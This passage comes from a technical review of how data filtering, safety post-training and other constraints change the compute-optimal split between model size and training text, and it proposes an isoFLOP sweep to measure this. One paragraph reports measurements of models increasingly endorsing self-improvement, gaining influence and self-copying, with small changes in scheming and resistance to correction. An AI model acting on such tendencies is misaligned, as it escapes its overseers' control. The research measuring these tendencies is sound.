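An overall benchmark average can mix intended capability losses with unintended ones. Rathi and Radford classed six of MMLU's 57 subjects as medical. If filtering lowered the score on those six by 15 points and left the other 51 unchanged, the average across equally weighted subjects would fall by about 1.6 points. On a curve that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, recovering those points would take 44% more compute, even though the whole loss was intended. The same distinction applies to refusals after ordinary safety training,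 which is meant to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent but not how soap works. Researchers should list the forbidden subjects in advance and calculate the added compute from the scores on the rest.

### The cost to everything else

Filtering can make a model worse at other subjects, because it may remove harmless text by mistake and because even correctly removed text may have helped the model learn neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering individual tokens keeps much of the non-medical text that document filtering would remove. In tests on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering for the same loss on medicine.

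Two other studies used different methods and subjects.

| Study | Largest model | Effect on the removed subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine slowed 7,000-fold by token removal, 30-fold by document filtering | Slight loss in biology, none noticed elsewhere |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning | General knowledge slowed by 6% |
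| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Resisted relearning over 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats | No loss observed |

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia but let text labelled as biology, the unwanted subject, change only a dedicated set of parameters. Setting those parameters to zero after training removed much of the model's biology knowledge and left most other knowledge in place. The method handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because biology text that was not labelled also tends to change the dedicated parameters. Restoring the altered model's biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took about seven times as much fine-tuning text as it did for a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining.

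Of these results, the 6% figure comes closest to expressing the loss of wanted capabilities as an amount of compute. It comes from one small model, and it doesn't show whether the best split of compute would shift toward a larger model or more training text. If the whole slowdown came from losing about 6% of the useful parameters, a developer could compensate with a larger model, and the best ratio would fall from 20 tokens per parameter to about 19. If it came from the model learning less from each token, the developer would need more text, and the ratio would rise to about 21. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes and amounts of text could distinguish these explanations.

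O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out documents that could teach the biology behind biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They saw no loss of unrelated capabilities.

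That result does not rule out a drop in capability large enough to matter. On a benchmark that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, making up for an unnoticed 1-point drop would take 26% more compute. Rathi and Radford's finding of no noticeable drop outside biology has the same limitation, and their smaller models were too weak for the benchmarks to show any effect of filtering. Converting the loss on non-medical text into compute, as they did for medical text, would give a more sensitive test.

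### The compute used by the filter

Filtering also takes compute. To limit this, O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for a list of suspect terms, which ordinary processors can do with little compute. More than 91% of pretraining documents passed this search. They then ran a classifier on only the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model.

Rathi and Radford's classifier had to read every token. Their final version was built on a 224-million-parameter model, so reading one token takes about 0.45 billion operations. Training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 10.9 billion, so the classifier adds about 4%, or twice that if the parameter count covers only one of its two halves. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add only 0.1 to 0.2%. Training the classifier also takes compute, but only once.

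In the compute formula used earlier, K·N^a·D^b, filtering has a = 0 and b = 1, because the work grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model. Filtering therefore slightly increases the compute needed to add text relative to adding parameters. An overhead of 0.83% would lower the best ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to about 19.5, a shift far too small to detect in a sweep.

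A developer cannot add this kind of filtering to a finished model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A developer who includes filtering in a sweep therefore has to pretrain every model again, but can reuse the same base models when sweeping later safety training.

Filtering may also change how much safety training a model needs afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After the same training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford also cite earlier studies in which removing toxic text made models harder to train against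 toxicity, so the benefit may depend on removing a distinct subject rather than a style of speech.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, so these models need other safeguards too. A developer who combines filtering with later safety training should measure the capability loss from the two together, since safety training may reduce capability more or less in a filtered model than in an ordinary one.

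## Testing whether the best split moves once post-training is included

Testing whether safety training moves the best ratio of tokens to parameters would require an isoFLOP sweep in which every model gets the same safety training. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary model size, pretraining text and post-training together, but their post-training taught chess, mathematics or instruction following. None isolates safety training, so the evidence is indirect. The experiments also disagree about whether longer pretraining makes a model easier or harder to train further, and the answer affects which way the ratio would move.

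### A joint law from chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. Their pretraining text was 54 billion tokens of human games. They ran an isoFLOP sweep over ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, at eleven budgets between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They then took models of four sizes, between 20 and 680 million parameters, pretrained for different lengths of time, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each model on puzzles with written-out lines of play before applying reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

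The results fit a simple law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/10²⁰).

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, L is its loss at the end of pretraining, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the solve rate after 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

Small reductions in pretraining loss led to large increases in the solve rate. With the fitted constants for puzzles of medium difficulty, reducing the loss L from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the solve rate f from 24% to 43%. The gain g depended more on the amount of pretraining text than on model size. Across several refits, ten times as much text raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

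To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out the runs of one size at a time, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, so the law is least reliable when extrapolating to larger sizes, which is where it matters most.

They then used the law to score thousands of combinations of model size, pretraining text and reinforcement learning without training them. In the best combinations, the amount of pretraining text did not differ systematically from the amount that minimises pretraining loss for the same pretraining compute. On this evidence, adding a large reinforcement-learning stage leaves the best split roughly unchanged.

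However, the form of the law makes that result almost inevitable. Model size and the amount of text affect f only through the loss, so the split with the lowest loss also has the highest f. Only g could move the optimum, and at 10¹⁹ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, a tenfold change in the ratio of tokens to parameters changes the g term by less than one percentage point.

The main evidence is how well f fits. At high reinforcement-learning compute, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and solve rate was −0.99 across all four model sizes. If large models had done better than small ones with the same loss, the points for each size would have formed separate curves, and the best split would have moved towards larger models. The same check would work for safety training, by testing whether large and small models with equal pretraining loss are equally capable once both meet the safety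 target.

Reinforcement learning took about 20 to 28% of total compute in the best chess combinations. If it had needed the same number of attempts at every model size, a share that large would have raised the best ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to between 37 and 50, using the Chinchilla constants. But in the chess law, the solve rate depends on the compute used for reinforcement learning and hardly at all on the number of attempts. A larger model therefore needs proportionally fewer attempts than a smaller one with the same loss, which means the exponent a defined earlier is near 0 instead of 1. Nobody has shown whether larger models also need proportionally fewer safety examples. Canale's exponent of 0.60 for text classifiers under attack lies between the two cases.

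Shen and colleagues also tested for the pattern outside chess, using a language model of about a billion parameters pretrained mainly on mathematical text. They compared 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained for longer improved faster during it. This test used only one model size, so it can't show whether the best split moves.

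### How much compute reinforcement learning should get

For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The model had not learned enough from human games at small budgets for reinforcement learning to help much, but at large budgets, training on more human games brought little improvement and reinforcement learning helped more.

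Part of that rise comes from holding the model size fixed. A 20-million-parameter model soon learns most of what it can from pretraining, so extra compute has to go to post-training. When the model could grow with the budget, the best share rose only from about 20%, when the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. Many allocations near the best one scored almost as well, but the whole range of near-best shares rose with compute.

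The recommended share also depends on how performance is measured. Shen and colleagues measured how often a model solved a puzzle in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16. More reinforcement learning kept raising the single-attempt score, but for the larger models it barely changed the 16-attempt score and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the compute on pretraining was therefore often better for the 16-attempt score.

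A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), gives a different answer about large budgets. It replaces the language model with a system simple enough to solve with equations. Pretraining finds the important directions in a set of unlabelled data. A single-layer classifier then learns to make yes-or-no decisions from those directions. In supervised fine-tuning, it gets a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward only when every decision in a series is correct.

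The reward rule makes reinforcement learning slow to start. A classifier that guesses at random gets all six decisions in a series right about 1.6% of the time, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. At 90% accuracy per decision, it gets all six right 53% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning gets the classifier through the slow period, but wrong labels limit how much the classifier can learn from it. Using both stages worked best at all budgets where compute was the limiting factor.

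In this model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget and then falls, possibly because of two opposing effects. Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning worth a larger share of the fine-tuning compute. But a larger fine-tuning budget favours more supervised training, because a longer supervised stage also raises the accuracy that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. The chess experiments couldn't have shown the second effect, because every model had the same supervised stage and any additional post-training compute went to reinforcement learning.

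The equations describe a much simpler system than a language model, and Patel and colleagues keep its size fixed, so the equations cannot be used to find the best split between parameters and text. They do show that a trend in the best allocation can reverse as the budget grows. If a developer found that the share for a safety phase rose over a hundredfold range of compute, it might not keep rising beyond that range.

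### Does longer pretraining help or hurt?

The chess results favour longer pretraining, but the OLMo-1B experiments suggest that it can do harm. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about the same as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The second half of its pretraining therefore brought little or no net benefit on these benchmarks.

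Springer and colleagues use the term "progressive sensitivity" to describe how a change of fixed size to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has been pretrained. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this damage grows. Later, the damage grows faster than the model improves, so the loss after fine-tuning falls and then rises as pretraining gets longer. When the changes are larger, the loss starts rising earlier in pretraining.

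They prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the damage from random noise in the parameters, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning a feature therefore helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so after some point more pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

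Gentler fine-tuning can postpone this point, but the model may learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues tested this with 30-million-parameter models on six fine-tuning datasets, choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task at each length of pretraining. On four of the six, the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning still got worse once pretraining was long enough. The harm can be avoided if the best learning rate falls fast enough as pretraining gets longer, because the smaller updates then make up for the model's greater sensitivity.

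If safety training behaves like this kind of fine-tuning, it would favour a larger model trained on less text, although the effect may be negligible near 20 tokens per parameter.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two sets of results differ. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and, from checkpoints saved along the way, ran supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Springer and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. They also measured what the models forgot, whereas the chess study measured only how well its models learned the new task. So longer pretraining may speed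 up learning under reinforcement learning and still make a model more likely to forget under supervised fine-tuning.

The two methods might then move the best split in opposite directions. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of making reinforcement learning more effective on hard mathematics problems. The first added 10 billion tokens of text, mostly about mathematics and reasoning, which raised pretraining compute by 20%. The second used a 4-billion-parameter model, which quadrupled pretraining compute. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it than the original model. The extra text produced a much larger gain.

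The additional text was chosen to suit the task, so this may not be a reason to favour text over parameters in general. Ten billion tokens of ordinary web pages might have helped much less. For safety training, the equivalent would be pretraining text about harm, refusal or good conduct, and its effect is more a question of what the data contain than of how much there is.

In a 2024 study summarised by Shen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed set of examples and found that the results depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining text. The study concerns how well models learn a new task, not what they lose, but like progressive sensitivity, it favours larger models over more pretraining text. A developer who relies on supervised fine-tuning for safety therefore has some reason to expect a lower best ratio of text to model size. For reinforcement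 learning, the evidence suggests either no change or slightly more text.

### Where the base models start

Safety training might also have to change some base models more than others. If larger models were more likely to give harmful answers before safety training, they would need to change more to reach the same target.

Held and colleagues tested their isoFLOP models on 154 small datasets in which each question has an answer that reflects some risky tendency. They measured the probability that the compute-optimal model at each budget gave to the risky answers. As compute grew, the models became more likely to endorse statements about improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves, but not statements about scheming or resisting correction. The largest change in the latter two was a fall of 0.39 percentage points in resistance to correction for each tenfold increase in compute,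 or about 0.8 points over the whole range. The gap between these two tendencies and the three rising ones was small in models trained on openly licensed text and wider in models trained mostly on web text.

A fall that small would hardly affect the amount of safety training needed, though the three rising tendencies might increase it at larger budgets. The questions are a poor substitute for harmful requests, because a model can agree with a statement about seeking influence without being any more willing to help someone make a weapon. This comparison also follows only the best model at each budget, so it doesn't show how the starting behaviour varies between large and small models with equal compute.

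Their tests on regional varieties of English suggest that such variation is possible. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps in performance between American English and other varieties changed. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more text, all varieties improved together and the gaps hardly changed. If harmful behaviour also depended more on model size than on text, models at the two ends of an isoFLOP curve would begin post-training with different levels of it. This would be straightforward to measure, because Held and colleagues have released all 255 models.

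### A sweep that would settle it

A direct test needs one isoFLOP sweep, one safety recipe and one safety target. The sweep would use five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, with seven model sizes at each budget. Each size would be √2 times the one before, giving ratios from 2.5 to 160 tokens per parameter. Training each combination three times from different random starting points would take 105 pretraining runs.

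| Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Smallest and largest model | Compute for 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 91 million | 32 to 258 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 162 million | 57 to 459 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 289 million | 102 to 816 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 513 million | 181 million to 1.5 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 913 million | 323 million to 2.6 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

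The test would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs in total, roughly 0.5% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 2,100 hours, so a university group could afford it.

A first version could skip pretraining and apply the safety phase to the models that Held and colleagues released, which cover the same range of budgets. Repeating the test on models trained on each of their three pretraining datasets would show whether the result depends on the data, but it wouldn't replace repeated runs on the same data.

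The safety recipe should be supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, on a fixed set of conversations. Fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters on 20 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the largest budget. Reinforcement learning would be much slower than its FLOP count implies. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps on a 50-million-parameter chess model took about 160 hours of chip time. At that rate, 105 models would take 16,800 hours, eight times as long as pretraining them all. Reinforcement learning can also fail on weak models. Bansal and colleagues found that some runs never improved when they started from checkpoints pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, and the best-split models at the three smallest budgets in the table would be pretrained on fewer than 6 billion. The drawback of leaving out reinforcement learning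 is that the sweep would measure the tax of supervised and preference training, which may be larger than that of reinforcement learning.

The safety target could be a 5% violation rate with a cap on over-refusal, but it must also include the number of attempts. A model that gives a harmful reply 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in 16 independent attempts. The chess results also show that training can improve the score for one attempt without improving the score for 16.

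Few models will finish the safety phase with a harmful-reply rate of exactly 5%, so the researchers should save several versions of each model during that phase, plot capability against the rate of harmful replies, and read off the capability at 5%. They should try several learning rates for every model and keep the one that preserves the most capability at the 5% target. Using a single learning rate for all models would exaggerate the damage to those with long pretraining, because of progressive sensitivity.

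The best measure of capability is the loss on correct answers to harmless questions, checked against accuracy on the same questions. The questions should cover many subjects, because a sweep scored on one benchmark could give a badly wrong estimate of the average compute that safety training adds. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a single change in how the pretraining documents were chosen improved results on one benchmark as much as using 10.4 times the compute would have, but on another only as much as using 1.8 times the compute.

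The analysis could also follow that study's method. For each way of choosing documents, the researchers trained 53 models and fitted a complete scaling law, then compared the laws. Here, the analysis would compare the law for the base models with the law for the same models after the safety phase. A third version of each model, trained for the same number of steps on helpful conversations with no refusals, would separate the effect of safety training from the effect of any further training.

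Fitting a parabola through the seven model sizes at each budget, before and after safety training, would give the best ratio in each case. The difference between each pair of models is the tax at that N and D, and fitting T·D^h/N^g to these differences would give g and h separately. The researchers should also record the compute used in the safety phase, so that they can calculate the best split with and without it.

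If repeated runs differ by about 0.01 in loss, three runs per size would be enough to detect a shift from 20 to 26 tokens per parameter at a single budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the Chinchilla constants, each fitted ratio would have a standard error of about 7% and the difference between the two would have a standard error of about 10%, so the shift would be nearly three standard errors. With only one run per size, it would be 1.6 standard errors and easy to dismiss as chance. Differences in how well the models meet the safety target would add to this noise.

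### What each result would mean

| Effect of safety training on the isoFLOP curves | Likely change in the formula | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| They rise by the same amount everywhere | E is higher | Keep the ratio, but expect the cost in compute to grow with scale |
| They rise in proportion to the reducible loss | A and B are higher by the same factor | Keep the ratio and multiply the compute by a constant |
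| Their lowest points move towards larger models | A is higher, or g + h is positive | Use fewer tokens per parameter |
| Their lowest points move towards smaller models | B is higher, or large models lose more | Use more tokens per parameter |
| The shift in their lowest points changes with the budget | α or β is different, or safety takes up a fixed number of parameters | Sweep larger budgets before relying on a projection |

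If the chess law carried over, the lowest points would not move, whereas progressive sensitivity predicts a move towards larger models, though perhaps one too small to detect, because none of the ratios in the sweep exceeds 160 tokens per parameter. A few additional runs at higher ratios would show whether the tax grows at the ratios that developers now use. Training a 100-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter, takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a single run at the largest budget.

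Finding no shift would be useful too. With the noise assumed above, the sweep could rule out changes of more than about 20% in the best ratio at the largest budget. A developer who ignored a smaller change would waste less than 1% of the compute. Even without a shift, a rise in the curves could increase the compute needed by far more than that.

### Why small models may not show it

The best model at the largest budget has just under a billion parameters, and only five of the 35 combinations of size and budget have more. Models this small may give a misleading answer, partly because they can't do the things that safety training is meant to prevent. A 100-million-parameter model can't produce working instructions for a nerve agent. It can learn to refuse from the wording of a request, which probably takes little capacity and has little effect on its other abilities. In a large model, safe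 behaviour may depend on distinguishing legitimate from dangerous chemistry. If so, the overlap between safety and capability would appear only in models that have learned some chemistry.

The capability tests have a similar problem. Shen and colleagues left the hardest puzzles out of the overall scores because the models rarely solved them. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to the maximum score, so the measured benefit of more reinforcement learning shrank. Only the puzzles of medium difficulty gave usable estimates for all four model sizes. A safety sweep would need questions on which both a 30-million and a 2.6-billion-parameter model have room to get better or worse. Loss on correct answers is more likely than accuracy to meet this condition.

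Even a clear result might not extend to larger models. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the tax became a gain at around 10 billion parameters, well above the largest model in the sweep. A sweep of smaller models could show that the tax shrinks with size, but not whether it levels off at zero or becomes a gain. Safety recipes may also need to change with scale. In the work on choosing pretraining documents, the best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³. If the best safety data changed as much, researchers who used one fixed recipe throughout the sweep would mistake the effect of a wrong recipe for an effect of model size.

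The sweep could be extended to larger budgets, but the compute required grows quickly. Seven models at 10²¹ FLOPs each, trained once, would take more than twice the compute of the whole original sweep, and the best size would be about 2.9 billion parameters. Five models at 10²² FLOPs each would take about 16 times as much as the original sweep. The best size would then be about 9 billion parameters, close to where Bai and colleagues saw the change of sign.

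## Other constraints that change the best split

Some constraints on how developers train or use a model change the best ratio of tokens to parameters, in one case by a factor of 50 or more. None of them is safety training, so the evidence is indirect. They show that a constraint must add loss or compute that differs between small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on little in order to change the best ratio. A constraint that adds almost no compute can therefore change the ratio, while one that makes every training step take nine times as much compute may not.

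### Noise in every training step

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's text barely changes the probability of any training outcome, so the finished model reveals little about that person. To enforce this, the developer limits how much each example can affect a parameter update, then adds enough random noise to hide any single example's effect. The privacy budget, ε, sets how strict the guarantee is. With ε = 1, one person's text can make an outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

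McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. One formula they fitted is

L = E + A/N^0.47 + B/n^0.12 + C·ν^0.95·N^0.07,

where n is the number of training examples and ν is a rescaled measure of the noise in each update. The last term is the penalty for noise, and it grows by about 17% with each tenfold increase in model size. A likely reason is that every parameter receives noise, so a larger model receives more in total, while the cap on each example's pull stays the same. In the earlier notation this is a tax with g = −0.07, which favours a smaller model.

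An exponent of 0.07 is too small to change the split much. Most of the effect probably comes from batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update. A larger batch dilutes the noise, so using compute to enlarge the batch often helps more than using it to add parameters. In the experiments, batch size also seemed to matter more than model size or the number of updates.

For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, which makes the model roughly 10 to 50 times smaller than Chinchilla's rule would. Past a certain budget, extra compute hardly helps. With text from 10 million people and ε = 1, that budget was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, for a model of only 17 million parameters. They report that a private configuration close to the usual rule needed more than 100 times as much compute as the best one,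 whereas ordinary models lose little from a moderately wrong ratio.

The noise changes the best split through its effect on the loss, because capping the examples and adding the noise take little compute next to the rest of a training step. When McKenna and colleagues kept the cap but removed the noise, the best model size and amount of text again grew in roughly equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. However, the best ratio in this test was above 20, which McKenna and colleagues attributed to a batch size too large for efficient ordinary training. Comparing the private ratios with 20 therefore somewhat overstates the effect of the noise.

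Google used a revised version of this law to choose the settings for VaultGemma, a privately trained model with a billion parameters and ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model about 50 times larger.

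VaultGemma's final loss came within 1% of the prediction. This confirms the law at a single combination of model size and amount of text, but is weak evidence about where the optimum is, because a ratio four times too high also raises an ordinary language model's loss by a little less than 1% at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Private training still made the model much less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, against 71.3% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size and 51.1% for the much older GPT-2.

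### Training against attacks

An adversarial attack makes an image classifier name the wrong object by changing the pixels so slightly that a person usually wouldn't notice. In adversarial training, the developer searches at every step for the most damaging small change to each training image, then trains the classifier on the changed image.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws for this method on CIFAR10, a standard test with ten classes of small photographs. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images. One of their formulas is

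L = E′ + A/N^α + B′/D^β,

where D counts images, and E′ and B′ depend on how realistic those images are.

Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. An ordinary step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of an image through the network. An adversarial step takes 27, of which 21 are for a ten-step search for the damaging change and six are for the training update. Total training compute is about 7,822ND. This constant is much larger than the 6 in the language-model formula mainly because these networks apply each parameter at many places in an image, so the ratio of the two constants does not measure the compute that robustness adds.

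The ninefold increase in compute is the same for every model size and every image. In the earlier notation, a and b are both 1, so the factor of nine drops out of the condition for the best split, and the developer effectively has a ninth of the compute budget. The fitted exponents are 0.48 for model size and 0.52 for the number of images, so even a much smaller budget would hardly change the ratio of images to model size.

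Image quality mattered more. Under a simpler fitting method, the exponents were 0.56 for model size and 0.43 for number of images with the most realistic data, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the least realistic. The model learns less from poor images, so adding parameters becomes the better use of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues did not run the same sweep without attacks, so their results cannot show whether robust training changes the ratio at a given budget.

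The law also predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect images, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The paper's best classifier reached 73.7%. Such a ceiling corresponds to a higher E, so it would not change the best ratio.

Part of the ceiling comes from invalid test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best classifier had misclassified. Based on their answers, the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. A safety benchmark with mislabelled requests would produce a similar ceiling, which a researcher could mistake for a limit of the models.

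### Rounding a finished model

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters, or doing its arithmetic, with fewer bits per number. Developers often quantise a model after training to make it easier to run. The rounding takes very little compute and involves no learning, but it increases the model's loss. This increase grows with the amount of pretraining text and shrinks with model size, so quantisation can change the best split.

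In the small models with the highest ratios, Kumar and colleagues saw the loss after rounding rise as pretraining got longer. They found the same pattern of damage with three methods of rounding. For a model of fixed size, more text starts to do harm when

hτ > βB/D^β,

where τ is now the loss that rounding adds. The right-hand side measures how much the model still gains from a little more text, and the left-hand side how much faster the damage grows.

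The best split at fixed compute shifts well before that point. If rounding adds 5% to the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget and the damage grows with the square root of D/N, the best ratio is about 11 tokens per parameter, as in the earlier example of a tax. But if the model's size is fixed, extra text keeps improving the rounded model until about 190 tokens per parameter. More text could therefore still improve a model that is too small for its compute budget.

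Results for rounding during training are less consistent. In the law from Kumar and colleagues, the number of effective parameters that rounding removes does not depend on the amount of text. Rounding also reduces the compute needed for each step, but the reduction applies equally to parameters and text, so it does not affect their ratio.

*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the amount of training text does matter. In its experiments on models of 74 to 595 million parameters trained with 4-bit rounding, the added loss rose with the number of tokens and fell with model size, much as it does when developers round after training. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes rounding the numbers a model uses to make predictions, which limits what the model can represent, from rounding the calculation of updates, which affects only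 how it learns. In the paper's theoretical bound, rounding the numbers used for prediction adds an error, and more training does not necessarily remove it.

Although training at low precision leaves a model with fewer effective parameters, Kumar and colleagues found that it also made the model lose less performance when rounded further after training.

### Compute spent on use

To include the compute spent on serving users, Sardana and colleagues keep the ordinary loss formula and change only the bill. For a chosen loss, they find the N and D that minimise

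6ND + 2N·D_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens that users will put through the model, counting both prompts and replies.

The more use a developer expects, the further the best choice shifts towards a smaller model trained for longer. If a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model would process 100 billion tokens in use, the best way to match it is with a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much text. For a 30-billion-parameter model that would process 10 trillion tokens, the best match is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which uses 28% less compute in total and has about six times as many training tokens per parameter. The developer has to estimate demand before training, and the calculation assumes that demand would be the same for either model, although a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster.

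*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers users who draw k answers to each question and succeed if any of them is right. The training budget and the budget for answering are separate. A model with N parameters can make k = C_use/(2N) attempts, where C_use is the answering compute per token, so a model half the size gets twice as many. One version of the law adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula, where G and γ are fitted constants, and the condition for the best split becomes

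αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

The new term penalises large models because they get fewer attempts. The constraint is on compute, but it enters the condition in the same way as a tax that grows with model size.

In one experiment, every model had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training and the same compute for answering. A 37-million-parameter model, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and given 27 attempts at each question, solved 49.9% of the questions in LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and two attempts, and it solved 27.3%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The scores apply only when someone can recognise a right answer among the wrong ones, which is easier for a mathematics problem with a checkable solution than for open-ended advice.

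### How far the comparison with safety training goes

| Constraint | How it acts | Best tokens per parameter | Nearest counterpart in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Loss, at every step | 1,000 or more | Safety methods used throughout pretraining |
| Adversarial training of classifiers | Cost of every step, and a limit on accuracy | No shift shown | A phase that always takes the same share of pretraining compute |
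| Rounding after training | Loss added in a later phase | Lower | Forgetting during safety fine-tuning |
| Heavy use | Compute after training | Higher | A safety phase with a fixed number of examples |
| Many attempts per question | Fewer attempts for larger models | Higher | Drawing several replies and discarding unsafe ones |

Differential privacy shifts the best split the most, but it is probably the worst guide to the size of any effect from safety training, because it adds noise at every pretraining step, while safety training is a short final phase. McKenna and colleagues left private fine-tuning for future work, so their results do not show whether adding noise only during a short phase would change the split.

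A shift that large would also be hard to miss. Under the Chinchilla constants, raising the best ratio from 20 to 1,000 by making text less useful would require B to grow about fourfold. Returning to the old loss would then take about 45 times the compute. Some safety recipes do serious damage, as DirectRefusal did to reasoning, but GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after post-training, which is hard to reconcile with damage on that scale.

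A constraint can act on every training step without shifting the best split much. Shilov and colleagues kept biology in separate parameters throughout pretraining, which slowed the learning of general knowledge by only 6%. Privacy shifts the split so far because the noise greatly impairs learning and the developer can offset much of that effect by processing more text.

Rounding is closer in timing to safety training, and it shows that a late, brief change can still move the optimum. If fine-tuning did more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter, rounding would be a good guide to the direction in which safety training moves the optimum. Springer and colleagues found such damage, though mostly at ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter. Unlike rounding, fine-tuning has settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer can adjust to limit the damage.

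Heavy use raises the best ratio sixfold in the 30-billion-parameter example. A safety phase with a fixed number of examples would need about 90% as much compute as pretraining to have the same effect through its compute alone.

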